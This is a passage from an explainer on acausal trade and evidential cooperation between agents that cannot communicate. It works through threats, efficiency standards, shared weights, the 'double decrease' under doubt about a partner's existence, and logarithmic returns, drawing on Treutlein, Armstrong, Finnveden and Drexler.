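A different test is whether the target benefits from being known to refuse. If agent 1 is known to refuse ordinary trade, it gets 3 instead of 4, so agent 2's offer to help in return for help is a genuine trade. If agent 1 is known to ignore threats of harm, it gets 4 instead of 2.5, so the threat is extortion. The two tests agree here, but applying the second means working out how the other agent would have behaved if it had expected a different response, which is as difficult as the modelling problem the agents already face.

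The answer may differ between forms of acausal trade. A trader that simulates its partner can tailor a threat to it and predict whether it will give in. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), agents have only a general idea of each other, and an agent's decision to make threats is evidence that similar agents will threaten it too. Treutlein therefore considers threats even less relevant to ECL than to ordinary bargaining, but he leaves the choice of fallback open.

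Ignoring threats has its own risks. In Chicken, a driver may commit to going straight and regard the other driver's refusal to swerve as a threat, since nobody would choose to crash for its own sake. If both drivers reason this way, each ignores the other's apparent threat and they crash.

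## Is the deal efficient?

The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and normalised-sum rules all select an efficient deal if they start from an accurate account of what the agents can do for each other. Agents that cannot communicate may have only a rough one. Their deal might then be the best they could make with what they knew, but still worse for everyone than one they would have made with better information.

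### Beliefs or facts?

A deal is efficient given the agents' beliefs if no other deal would raise one agent's expected utility without lowering another's. Each agent calculates its expected utility from what it believes when it acts. A deal is efficient given the facts if no other deal would raise one agent's actual utility without lowering another's, given which agents exist and what they can do.

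*Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when they evaluate people's welfare and whether they account for incentives. Treutlein evaluates deals at the stage when each agent knows its own values and situation but not the others', because this allows agents to have different beliefs.

An example from Oesterheld shows how much the stage matters. Two agents will each get one chance to use a distant machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. An agent can send cake to itself or send 20% more to the other agent. The first agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the second has the opposite taste. Suppose that both flavours are equally likely, and that an agent can send itself one unit of cake, worth 2 to it in its favourite flavour and 1 in the other.

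| Deal | Utility if the machine makes the agent's favourite | Utility if it makes the other flavour | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| All the cake goes to whoever likes that flavour more | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Once the agents know the flavour, sending cake to each other is efficient, since any change that gives one of them more cake gives the other less. Before they learn the flavour, both expect to do better under the deal in the last row. So a deal can be efficient whatever the facts turn out to be and still be inefficient given the agents' beliefs. The deal in the last row is efficient by both standards, but it leaves one agent with nothing. If that agent hadn't committed before learning the flavour, it would want to back out.

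The standards can also differ in the other direction when agents are unsure who exists. If an agent helps a partner who turns out not to exist, it gives something up and nobody benefits. The help is wasteful given the facts, but it may have been part of an efficient deal given what the agent believed.

If both agents exist and know everything relevant about each other, their beliefs match the facts, so a deal between them is efficient by both standards or by neither. This is true of Alice and Bob, who have 10 and 5 units of a resource.

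### Equal rates of exchange

Spending s units of the resource on Bob gives him √(2s) units of utility, so giving him x units of utility takes x²/2 units of the resource. Raising his utility slightly further then takes x units of the resource per unit of utility, and those x units could have given Alice x units of utility instead. The agent can therefore turn Alice's utility into Bob's at a rate of x units of hers per unit of his, which economists call a marginal rate of substitution.

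With no deal, Alice produces nothing for Bob, so her rate is 0. Bob produces √10 for himself, so his rate is about 3.16. Suppose Alice produces 0.1 units of utility for Bob and he produces 0.1 less for himself. Alice uses only 0.005 units of the resource to do this, but it frees 0.31 of Bob's, which he can use to benefit her. Bob is exactly as well off as before, and Alice gains about 0.31.

The agents can make a swap like this whenever their rates differ, as long as each can still move resources in the required direction. The agent with the lower rate produces a little more for Bob, the agent with the higher rate produces a little more for Alice, and this leaves a surplus. So when both can still move resources, a deal is efficient only if their rates are equal.

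In this example, the rates are equal when Alice and Bob spend the same amount on Bob. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on him, and both rates are about 1.92.

A deal can benefit both agents and still fail this test. If Alice spends 1 unit on Bob and he spends 3 on himself, she gets 11 and he gets 3.86, which is better for both than no deal. But their rates differ, at 1.41 and 2.45. If each spent 2 units on Bob, Alice would still get 11 and he would get 4. They spend 4 units on Bob in both cases, so the loss comes from how they divide that spending.

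### Why the first unit of help can cost almost nothing

Alice loses almost nothing by giving her first small piece of help, because her rate is 0. Hanson (2012), in *Marginal charity*, makes this point more generally. People and organisations usually choose what is best for themselves, which usually differs somewhat from what would be best for everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Tiny steps towards an incrementally better world* (2013) gives the example of someone who has eaten just the right amount, to whom one mouthful more or less hardly matters.

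The reason is that a curve is flat at its peak. Tabarrok, in *Marginal Competition*, gives a short proof. Let π(x) be the chooser's own payoff, let W(x) be the welfare of society, and suppose that π is highest at x = m. If the chooser moves a small distance Δ from m in the direction that helps society, then

- the chooser loses about −½π″(m)Δ², because π′(m) = 0,
- society gains about W′(m)Δ.

Halving Δ halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter, so the gain per unit of loss grows without limit as Δ shrinks.

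Tabarrok applies this to monopolies. If a monopolist can sell Q units at a price of 10 − Q and pays 2 to make each one, its highest profit is 16, from selling 4 units at a price of 6. Lowering the price to 5.90 reduces its profit by only 0.01, while the deadweight loss, which is the value of the trades that the high price prevents, falls by about 0.40.

The two-room example has the same structure. When agent 1 gives agent 2 the first 0.01 units of help, agent 1 loses 0.00005 and agent 2 gains 0.01, which is 200 times as much. When agent 1 increases the help from 0.99 to 1, it loses another 0.00995, almost as much as agent 2 gains from the increase.

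Treutlein uses Hanson's idea to show that agents with different goals can usually gain something from trade. Agents that have been pursuing only their own goals can start helping each other at no marginal cost. But the gains may be tiny. If marginal cost in the two-room example rose 100 times as fast, each agent would stop after giving 0.01 and would gain only 0.005. 80,000 Hours is similarly cautious about trying to do good this way, since each further step costs more and achieves less. It would be very surprised if the method could use more than about 5% of someone's income.

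Giving the first unit can also require a sacrifice. With no deal, Bob would have to give up about 0.32 of his own utility for each unit he gave Alice, because he has used all his resources and could still benefit from more. Trade is still worthwhile for him because Alice can increase his utility while losing little of her own.

### The same weights for everyone

An agent that wants to compromise needs to rank outcomes in a way that takes the other agents' utilities into account. It seems reasonable to require that if everyone likes one outcome at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. Oesterheld and Treutlein both use a version of Harsanyi's theorem that any compromise utility function that meets this requirement is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine whether all the agents have to use the same weights.

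Treutlein proves that in general they do. His theorem assumes that utilities are additive and that each agent chooses the action in its own part of the world that maximises some weighted sum of everyone's utilities. It has two parts:

- If all the agents use the same positive weights, the outcome is Pareto efficient.
- If two agents use different weights, and the set of utilities that each agent can produce has a smooth boundary, the outcome is not Pareto efficient.

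Only the ratios between weights matter, so an agent that weights two utilities at 1 and 2 ranks outcomes the same way as one that weights them at 10 and 20.

The first part holds because, when utilities are additive, the weighted sum splits into a separate piece for each agent's part of the world. If every agent maximises its own piece, together they maximise the whole sum. An outcome that was better for one agent and no worse for any other would have a higher sum, so no such outcome exists.

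For the second part, start from an efficient outcome.

1. The set of feasible outcomes is convex, so the efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities.
2. Each agent's action must then maximise its own piece of that sum. Otherwise the agent could increase the sum by changing its action.
3. On a smooth boundary, each efficient action is best for only one set of weights, which the slope at that point determines.
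4. All the agents must therefore be using the weights from step 1.

With two agents, using the same weights means having equal rates of exchange. Each agent's rate is the slope at the point it chooses, so different rates mean different weights. In the Nash solution for Alice and Bob, both act as if a unit of Bob's utility were worth 1.92 units of Alice's. If they both used a weight of 2 instead, they would each spend 2 units on Bob and get 11 and 4, which is also efficient. Efficiency requires both agents to use the same weights, but those weights can favor one agent over the other.

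Oesterheld had already argued, without a formal proof, that agents who favour their own goals miss some gains from trade. Suppose that each of two agents will have to choose between 10 units of utility for itself and 10.5 for the other. If both count the other's utility at 90% of their own, both keep the 10, when they could have had 10.5 each. They would then have a reason to keep trading until each valued the other's utility nearly as much as its own.

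The condition about smooth boundaries matters because many different weights lead to the same action at a corner. In the version of the two-room example where an agent can give only 1 unit or nothing, giving lowers the agent's own utility by ½. An agent therefore gives if it counts the other's utility at more than half of its own. If agent 1 counts it at 60% and agent 2 at 70%, their weights differ, but both give and the result is efficient. Treutlein thinks his result carries over to some degree when there are corners. How much disagreement it allows depends on how sharp the corners are.

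The theorem is convenient for agents that can't communicate. Oesterheld shows that when every agent's utility is additive, the compromise utility is too. An agent that knows the common weights can therefore maximise its own part of that utility without working out exactly what the others will do. It still needs some reason to think the others are using the same weights.

The theorem also works with either standard of efficiency. Judging a deal by the agents' beliefs means replacing actual utilities with expected ones, as Treutlein does in his model of agents that are uncertain about each other. This changes the slopes, so weights that are efficient given the agents' beliefs may not be efficient given the facts.

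### A test for two thresholds

In the two-room example, the theorem reduces to a single multiplication. Suppose both agents certainly exist and have thresholds t₁ and t₂. Marginal cost equals the help already given, so agent 1 gives t₁ and gains t₂ − t₁²/2, while agent 2 gives t₂ and gains t₁ − t₂²/2.

By stopping at t₁, agent 1 treats a unit of u₂ as worth t₁ units of u₁. Agent 2 treats a unit of u₁ as worth t₂ units of u₂, so for agent 2 a unit of u₂ is worth 1/t₂ units of u₁. They use the same weights only if t₁ = 1/t₂. The deal is therefore efficient exactly when

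t₁ × t₂ = 1.

A small change to the deal also shows this. If agent 1 gives a tiny extra amount ε, it loses t₁ε. Suppose agent 2 makes up this loss in full by giving t₁ε more, and so loses t₁t₂ε itself. Agent 1 is then no better or worse off, and agent 2's net gain is ε(1 − t₁t₂). More help on both sides can therefore make both agents better off if the product of the thresholds is below 1, and less help on both sides can do so if the product is above 1.

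| t₁ | t₂ | Product | Agent 1 gains | Agent 2 gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Efficient and equal |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.930 | Efficient but unequal |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1 | −0.458 | 1.278 | Efficient, but agent 1 loses |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.469 | 0.469 | Wasteful |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.680 | Wasteful |

Since both agents certainly exist, these results hold for both standards of efficiency.

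With thresholds of 1.5 and 0.67, agent 1 would be better off with no deal. The outcome is still efficient, because agent 1 can do better only if agent 2 does worse. An efficient deal benefits both agents only if t₁ is between about 0.79 and 1.26. With thresholds of 1.25 and 0.8, t₁ is almost at the upper limit, so agent 1 gains hardly anything.

The last row shows that whether a threshold is wasteful depends on the other agent's threshold. Agent 1 stops at 1, as it does in the equal deal, but the outcome is wasteful because agent 2 stops at 0.8. Thresholds of 1.1 and 0.91 would give them about 0.304 and 0.687, a slight improvement for both.

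The agents lose little if their thresholds are slightly below 1. If both use the same threshold t, each gains (1 − t)²/2 less than it would at a threshold of 1. The loss is 0.005 at a threshold of 0.9, 0.031 at 0.75 and 0.125 at 0.5. The first unit of help requires little sacrifice and the last adds little gain because the agents are near a peak in both cases.

The product doesn't depend on how the agents scale their utilities. Multiplying all of agent 1's utilities by ten makes t₁ ten times as large and t₂ a tenth as large. A rule that both thresholds should be 1 would then give a different deal, but the product would still identify the same efficient deals.

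The test also works for Alice and Bob, whose marginal costs follow a different pattern. Under the Nash solution, Alice gives up 1.92 units of her utility for the last unit she gives Bob, and Bob gives up 0.52 of his for the last unit he gives Alice, so the product of their marginal costs is 1. With no deal, their marginal costs are 0 and 0.32, so the product is 0.

If the agents doubt each other's existence, or have different ideas about which deal is fair, their thresholds may not multiply to 1.

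### Several ways to carry out one deal

Even when two agents have settled on the same pair of utilities, they may not know which actions to take. Treutlein gives an example in which each agent can produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, and both get 0 without a deal. The Nash solution gives each agent 1. They can reach it if both produce (0.5, 0.5), if one produces (2, −1) and the other (−1, 2), or in infinitely many other ways.

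Suppose agent 1 chooses (2, −1), expecting agent 2 to choose (−1, 2), but agent 2 chooses (0.5, 0.5). The total is (2.5, −0.5), so agent 2 ends up worse off than with no deal, although both agents were trying to carry out the same deal, with a total of (1, 1).

The result is still efficient. Treutlein proves that this always holds when utilities are additive. The agreed outcome maximises some weighted sum, and each agent's part of the outcome maximises that agent's term in the sum. If the agents combine parts from different plans, every term is still at its maximum, so the sum is too, and the mistake changes only who gets the gains.

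The problem disappears if the set of feasible outcomes is strictly convex, meaning the midpoint between any two distinct outcomes lies strictly inside the set. Suppose agent 1 could reach the same efficient outcome with either of two actions that affect the agents' utilities differently. By the previous result, pairing one of these actions with the partner's response to the other would give a second outcome with the same maximum weighted sum. The midpoint would also have that sum, so it would lie on the edge of the set. Strict convexity rules this out, so each agent's part of the deal is unique.

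In Treutlein's example, the edge is a straight line, and agents can move along it without changing the weighted sum. In the two-room example, the edge is curved, and both agents can gain ½ only if each gives 1.

But strict convexity guarantees this only for efficient outcomes. If the agents settled on a gain of 0.375 each, they could get it by both giving 0.5 or by both giving 1.5. If one gave 0.5 and the other gave 1.5, the first would gain 1.375 and the second would lose 0.625. Agents who can't communicate therefore have an extra reason to aim for an efficient deal, because the gains they settle on then determine what each should give.

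Treutlein doubts that non-unique actions will cause much trouble. The problem arises only if both agents' options have straight edges with exactly the same slope, which he considers unlikely. Even then, the agents could choose the simplest option, such as (0.5, 0.5). Matching slopes are more likely if the agents have the same technology, since they might then face exactly the same trade-offs. But agents that similar would probably also find the same option simplest.

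When utilities aren't additive, the wrong combination of actions can waste gains as well as redistribute them. Oesterheld mentions an agent that wants someone, somewhere, to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and doesn't care how many others also do so. Whether another agent helps it by working on the problem depends on what everyone else does, so the agents can't each maximise a separate part of the compromise.

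Oesterheld also adapts a puzzle from Hofstadter, in which twenty people each receive a letter and cannot communicate. If exactly five of them reply, those five get $1 billion each, and otherwise nobody gets anything. If all twenty reason alike, their best strategy is for each to reply with probability 1/4. Exactly five people then reply only about 20% of the time, and each person's expected payoff is about $51 million. If they could talk, they could draw lots to choose the five, and each person's expected payoff would be $250 million.

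## When do marginal-cost thresholds make the traders lose utility?

In the two-room example, each agent helps until its marginal cost reaches 1. That threshold is right only because both agents are certain that the other exists and takes part. Suppose instead that each assigns this a probability of q, the existence probability. If agent 1's partner is missing, agent 1 gets nothing in return. But agent 1 has to decide how much to help before it could find out, so it incurs the cost either way.

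The correct value of q may depend on whether an agent should treat its own existence as evidence that others exist, which is disputed. Armstrong's argument does not depend on the answer, because it concerns only how the gains change as q changes.

### The double decrease

Suppose both agents use the same threshold t. Marginal cost equals the help already given, so each agent gives t and pays t²/2. With probability q, its partner exists and gives it t. Each agent's expected gain is therefore

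qt − t²/2.

When t rises slightly, each agent gains q and loses t per unit of extra help, so raising t is worthwhile until t = q. At that point each agent gives q, loses q²/2 by giving it, and expects to receive q × q = q², for a net gain of q²/2.

| q | Help given | Cost | Expected help received | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.81 | 0.405 |
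| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Halving q cuts the gain to a quarter, and at q = 0.1 the gain is only a hundredth of what it is at q = 1. Armstrong calls this the double decrease. Doubt lowers an agent's chance of being helped, and it also reduces the help that arrives, because the partner has the same doubt and gives less.

The agents do better by cutting back, although the name could suggest otherwise. If both kept giving 1 whatever they believed, each would expect to gain q − ½. At q = 0.9 that is 0.4, slightly less than the 0.405 they expect when they cut back. At q = 0.5 it is zero, and at q = 0.1 it is a loss of 0.4.

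The probability q that the partner both exists and takes part reflects several doubts. Suppose agent 1 is 90% sure that someone occupies the other room. If someone does, agent 1 is 80% sure that this agent would trade without contact, and if so, 70% sure that it would settle on the same kind of deal. Together, these fairly small doubts reduce q to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5. If the partner has similar doubts, the traders lose three quarters of the gains from trade.

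### What the doubt costs

Some of this decrease would happen even without any ignorance, since nobody can trade with an empty room. To isolate the cost of not knowing, compare the agents with two others who face the same odds but find out whether their partner exists before they act. When there is a partner, both give 1 and gain ½. When there isn't, the lone agent gives nothing and loses nothing. Each therefore expects q/2 beforehand, and doubt costs

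q/2 − q²/2 = q(1 − q)/2.

The loss is largest at q = ½, where it is 1/8, a quarter of what two agents gain when they are certain of each other. As a fraction of what the informed agents would expect to gain, the loss is 1 − q, and this fraction keeps growing as q falls.

The loss has two parts. When the partner exists, both agents have given q instead of 1, and each gains (1 − q)²/2 less than it could have. When the partner doesn't exist, the agent has spent q²/2 on nobody. Weighting each part by its probability gives:

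| q | Informed agents expect | Uncertain agents expect | Loss from helping too little | Loss from helping nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.0045 | 0.0405 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0405 | 0.0045 |

Agents that are nearly sure their partner exists lose utility mainly through wasted help. They give almost the full amount, and one time in ten there is no partner to receive it. Agents that strongly doubt their partner exists waste very little, but they miss most of the gains from trade in the rare cases where both exist.

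None of this is a bargaining mistake. The expected gain from a shared threshold t can be rewritten as

q²/2 − (t − q)²/2,

so any threshold other than q makes both agents worse off by (t − q)²/2, given what they believe. Unequal thresholds don't help either, because the sum of the two expected gains is highest when both thresholds are q. The deal is therefore efficient given the agents' beliefs. If both exist, it is inefficient given the facts, since thresholds of q multiply to q² and not to 1.

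At q = 0.5, for example, two agents who both exist each gain 0.375, though either would have agreed to the deal worth 0.5. An agent with no partner loses 0.125. These outcomes average to the expected gain of 0.125. No other threshold recovers the difference between 0.375 and 0.5 unless the agents can get better evidence or commit before they know who exists.

### Other cost curves

The square in q²/2 comes from the assumption that marginal cost rises in proportion to the help already given. In *Acausal trade*, a later part of the same sequence, Armstrong calls the formula "obviously unrealistic". It is easy to see what happens with other curves:

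- If marginal cost is the square root of the help already given, each agent gives q² and gains q³/3. Halving q then cuts the gain to an eighth.
- If marginal cost is the cube of the help already given, each agent gives the cube root of q and gains ¾q^(4/3). Halving q leaves about 40% of the gain.

With the cube, the marginal cost of help is very low at first and rises steeply near the end. When doubt lowers the threshold, it therefore removes only a little help, from the units with the highest marginal cost. With the square root, marginal cost rises quickly at first, so a lower threshold removes a lot of help.

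Armstrong also describes an ideal trade in which one agent likes staples, another likes green things, and both make green staples. If colouring a staple takes no extra resources, both agents should help fully at any q above zero. The gain is then proportional to q, and the agents lose no utility by not knowing whether their partner exists, because helping a nonexistent partner wastes nothing.

At the other extreme, the marginal cost of help may be constant. Suppose each agent can give up to one unit of help, at a cost of 0.6 per unit. Agents then have no reason to give a medium amount. If q is above 0.6, every bit of help is worth giving, so each agent gives the full unit and expects a net gain of q − 0.6. If q is below 0.6, no help is worth giving.

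| q | Gain with rising marginal cost | Gain with constant marginal cost of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

The amount of help doesn't change until trade stops altogether, so this isn't a double decrease in Armstrong's sense, but the losses are larger. When q drops from 1 to 0.9, the agents lose a quarter of their gain, compared with 19% on the rising curve. Informed agents would expect 0.4q, so at the cut-off the agents lose 0.24 through ignorance, nearly twice the maximum loss in Armstrong's case.

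The uncertain agents can't do better than the informed ones, whatever the cost curve, because an informed agent could always ignore what it had learned and act as the uncertain agents do. How much the uncertain agents lose depends mainly on whether the first units of help have a low marginal cost.

### A cut-off for unequal partners

Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* works through similar cases with a constant cost, where the uncertainty is about how strongly the players' decisions are correlated rather than whether the other player exists. If two players can each pay $1 to give the other $3, and each thinks its own cooperation makes the other's 50 percentage points more likely, then cooperating is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to each. With perfect correlation it would be worth $2, so halving the correlation removes three quarters of the gain. Neither should pay if the correlation is below one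 third.

In another of Finnveden's cases, the first player can pay $1 to give the second $5, and the second can transfer any sum to the first. At 100% correlation, a transfer of $3 gives each of them a gain of $2. At 50% correlation, a transfer of $2.33 gives each an expected gain of about $0.17, roughly a twelfth as much.

Finnveden derives a general condition for such cases. Some mutually beneficial deal exists exactly when the product of two things is greater than 1: the influence that each player thinks its choice has on the other, multiplied together, and the benefit that each can provide per unit of its own cost, also multiplied together. In terms of marginal costs, this means

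(influence of 1 on 2) × (influence of 2 on 1) > (marginal cost of 1) × (marginal cost of 2).

If both agents have a marginal cost of 0.6, the condition is q² > 0.36, which gives the same cut-off as before. In the $5 gift case, the marginal costs are 0.2 and 1, so the players can trade if their influence on each other is above about 45%. One player's low marginal cost can therefore make up for the other's high marginal cost, or for the other's doubts. If both marginal costs are 0.6, a player who is certain of its partner can trade even if the partner is only 40% sure of it, because 1 × 0.4 is more than 0.36.

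The condition changes when there are many agents of each kind. Finnveden imagines agents who want paperclips and could make six staples with the resources needed for one paperclip, and agents who want staples and need equal resources to make either item. If one paperclip-maker and one staple-maker each have a 10% influence on the other, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, so they can't trade.

Now suppose there are vast numbers of both kinds of agent. A paperclip-maker's own sacrifice is tiny compared with the total sacrifice of all the other paperclip-makers who decide as it does. If its influence on them is only 20%, what its kind gives up in the deal is uncertain too. The deal then depends on how much influence it has on the other kind relative to its own kind. The product becomes (0.1 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.2) × 6 = 1.5, and a deal is possible. So low correlations don't prevent trade in a large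 universe if they are low both between the two kinds and within each.

### When the others may share one's own goals

Treutlein models doubt of this relative kind. In his two examples, there are very many agents, each belonging to one of two types with different goals. Each agent thinks that any other agent shares its type with probability p. Both types reason this way, so each thinks it is at least as common as the other. They choose the Nash bargaining solution as their compromise.

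In the first example, utility is the square root of the resources spent on a goal, and each agent has one unit of resources. Without a deal, every agent spends everything on its own goal. An agent then expects a utility of p from each other agent, because only agents of its own type produce anything it values.

If everyone instead spends a share s of its resources on the opposite type's goal, the average becomes

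p√(1 − s) + (1 − p)√s.

This is highest when s = (1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²), where it equals √(p² + (1 − p)²). The gain from trade, as a fraction of what the agent would get without a deal, is therefore

√(p² + (1 − p)²)/p − 1.

At p = 0.5, each agent splits its resources equally and produces √0.5, or about 0.71, for each goal. Without the deal, it would produce 1 for its own goal and nothing for the other. Its expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.71, a gain of 41%. At p = 0.75, each agent spends only 10% of its resources on the other type's goal, and its expected utility rises from 0.75 to 0.79, a gain of about 5%. An equal split at p = 0.75 would give each agent only 0.71, which is less than it would expect with no deal.

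Treutlein presents this as a confirmation of Armstrong's double decrease, and close to p = 1 the gain shrinks roughly with the square of 1 − p. But it shrinks faster between these two values of p, where halving the chance of meeting the opposite type, from 0.5 to 0.25, cuts the percentage gain to about an eighth of its earlier value. Doubt reduces only the benefit of a deal in Armstrong's model, but here it also increases the loss, because an agent that is more confident that others share its goals loses more when all of them divert resources away from those goals.

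On the square-root curve, marginal cost starts at zero, and the agents stop helping the other type when that cost reaches (1 − p)/p, the odds that another agent has the opposite type. This threshold falls from 1 at p = 0.5 to 1/3 at p = 0.75 and 1/9 at p = 0.9.

The fall in Treutlein's example is less bad than the fall in Armstrong's in one respect. Armstrong's agents expect less utility when they doubt each other more, whereas Treutlein's agents expect more as they become more confident that others share their type, up to 1 when p = 1. Treutlein's agents then have less to gain from trade because they already get more of what they want without it.

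Trade can also be worthwhile when one goal is more common than the other. In a variant of the square-root example, Treutlein supposes that three quarters of all agents have the first type and that everyone agrees on this. An agent of the more common type then assigns a 75% probability to meeting its own kind, just as in the case with the 5% gain. Yet under a Nash solution that weights each type by how common it is, the more common type's utility rises from 0.75 to about 0.92 (a gain of about 23%), and the rarer type's rises from 0.25 to about 0.39 (about 55%). The earlier case with p = 0.75 loses most of the gains because the two types have different beliefs, each thinking that the other is the rare one.

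Agents may well differ in this way, because an agent in a distant part of the universe has little evidence besides its own case, and that evidence always favours its own type. Treutlein also shows that doubts about whether other agents cooperate, or reason similarly enough, have the same effect as giving those agents less weight. The threshold stays the same if these doubts apply equally to both types, but falls if an agent's choice is a better guide to the choices of agents who share its values than to those of other agents.

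DiGiovanni suspects that this is the actual situation. Suppose both types are equally common, but an agent's choice is four times as good a guide to its own type as to the other. The threshold then falls from 1 to ¼, the same as if p were 0.8. With square-root returns, the gain would be at most about 3%. If DiGiovanni is right, the double decrease matters much more for evidential cooperation in large worlds than the comparison with empty rooms suggests.

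### Paretotopia

Treutlein's second example has the same types and beliefs but a different curve. Utility is the logarithm of the resources spent on a goal, and each agent has r units of resources. The logarithm comes from an argument about sharing wealth between people, which is unrelated to acausal trade.

Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, considers two parties whose total resources are about to grow. If utility is roughly the logarithm of resources, each doubling is worth the same, however rich one already is. The size of the expansion then decides whether it is worth fighting over the shares. Take two parties with half a unit each:

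| Total grows from 1 unit to | Each party's gain from an equal split | Gain from taking 90% | Gain from being left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

After a 50% expansion, the party that takes 90% gains more than twice as much as it would from an equal split, and the other party ends up poorer than it started. After a thousandfold expansion, taking 90% adds less than a tenth to the gain, and even the party with the small share is far better off than before. Drexler's name for the region of outcomes where all sides gain very much is "Paretotopia". (He expects automation by AI to make expansions of this size possible.)

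Drexler adds that trying to take everything risks conflict. If conflict would leave a party with only what it started with, an 8% risk of it is enough to make the attempt worse than an equal split after a thousandfold expansion. After a 50% expansion, the risk would have to be 59%.

Treutlein adopts only the shape of the curve. On a logarithmic curve, an agent can help a neglected goal with very little loss to its own. If an agent with 100 units increases its allocation to the other goal from 1 unit to 25, that goal's utility rises by 3.2, while the utility of the agent's own goal falls by less than 0.3.

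Under the Nash solution, each agent spends pr on its own goal and (1 − p)r on the other. The gain, again as a fraction of what the agent would get without a deal, is

(p log(pr) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)r)) / (p log r) − 1.

This holds as long as (1 − p)r is above 1. An agent in this model always leaves one unit for the other goal, at which point that goal's utility is zero. When (1 − p)r drops to 1, the Nash solution would have it spend no more than that, and trade ends. With 100 units this happens at p = 0.99. (Treutlein prints the cut-off as p = 1/r, but his formulas give p = 1 − 1/r. He also sets utility without a deal at log r, where log(r − 1) would be exact. The correction changes the figures below by less than half a percentage point.)

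| p | Threshold | Gain, square root | Gain, logarithm, r = 100 | Gain, logarithm, r = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 20% | 42% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

The thresholds depend only on p, so they are the same in both examples, but the amount of help an agent can give before reaching them differs. At p = 0.75, agents with square-root returns spend 10% of their resources on the other type, and agents with logarithmic returns spend 25%.

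With 100 units, the gain still falls from 70% to 17% as p rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so logarithmic returns weaken the double decrease but don't remove it. As resources grow without limit, the gain approaches the threshold, (1 − p)/p. With square-root returns, the gain is roughly half the square of the threshold when p is high. At p = 0.9, even agents with unlimited resources can therefore gain at most about 11% with logarithmic returns, which is almost 20 times the gain with square-root returns.

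Which curve is more realistic depends on what the agents want. Drexler has humans in mind, and even for them the logarithm is only an approximation. The 2024 article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a written version of the talk, notes that doubling an income of $100,000 and doubling one of $100 million would count equally on a logarithmic scale, although most people with an ordinary income would care much more about the first. If utility flattens out even faster than the logarithm, agents lose even less utility by giving away a large surplus, which favours trade. The article also mentions goods that have the opposite effect, such as status, where one party's gain is another's loss.

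By contrast, an agent that values every additional paperclip as much as the last has a constant marginal cost, however rich it is. It faces the sudden cut-off from the earlier example, and a thousandfold expansion doesn't move the cut-off.

### What the results assume

Both Armstrong's and Treutlein's calculations assume additive utilities. Agent 1's sacrifice costs it t²/2 whether or not agent 2 exists, so doubt about agent 2 affects only the expected benefit. Treutlein contrasts people who care about total well-being, whose utilities are additive, with people who care about average well-being across the universe. For someone who cares about the average, the value of making one more person happy depends on how many people there are elsewhere. Doubt about the other rooms would then change both the cost and the benefit of helping, so the agent could not calculate its threshold from only q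 and its own room's cost curve.

The result depends less on symmetry, which can be relaxed. Suppose that agent 2's room is certainly occupied, but agent 1's has only a 50% chance of being occupied. Agent 1, if it exists, is then certain that agent 2 exists, while agent 2 puts q at 0.5. Under the Nash solution, agent 1 gives 0.79 and agent 2 gives 0.63. Agent 1 expects to gain 0.31 and agent 2 expects to gain 0.20.

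So agent 1 loses more than a third of the 0.5 it would gain if both agents were sure of each other, even though it is sure of its partner. It has to give more than it gets because its partner discounts whatever it offers. In general, if the agents' credences in each other are q₁ and q₂, the product of their expected gains is (q₁q₂/2)². This product falls as either agent becomes less sure of the other, so a trader has reason to care how probable it looks to others as well as how probable they look to it.

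The assumption of a common prior is harder to drop. It means the agents would agree on all probabilities if they set aside what each knows about itself. In the last example, they disagree about q only because agent 1 knows of its own existence, and each can work out what the other believes. Without a common prior, an agent needs some other way to estimate its partner's doubts.

Small errors of this kind may not be serious. Suppose both agents put q at 0.9 but each wrongly thinks the other puts it at 0.5. Each then calculates a lopsided Nash solution in which it should give 0.74 instead of 0.9. By the formula (t − q)²/2, each loses only about 0.013, or 3% of the expected gain of 0.405. Here both agents happen to err in the same direction, and they still recognise the same rule.

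Treutlein warns that relaxing the common prior could reduce the gains further or make the analysis fail completely. Finnveden argues that agents in large worlds could naturally disagree, because each may update on its own existence and conclude that agents like itself are more common. These disagreements could prevent deals or, more rarely, make new ones possible. Finnveden's condition for a deal also requires common knowledge: the agents must know all the relevant quantities, know that the others know them, and so on. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation could survive substantial variation and uncertainty, but expects fair deals to become harder to find.

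## Can the loss be avoided?

When two agents doubt each other's existence, each holds back some help, and the help it does give may be wasted because the other agent does not exist. They could try to avoid this loss by committing to a deal before either knows that it will itself exist, or by learning more about each other before they act.

### A deal struck before anyone exists

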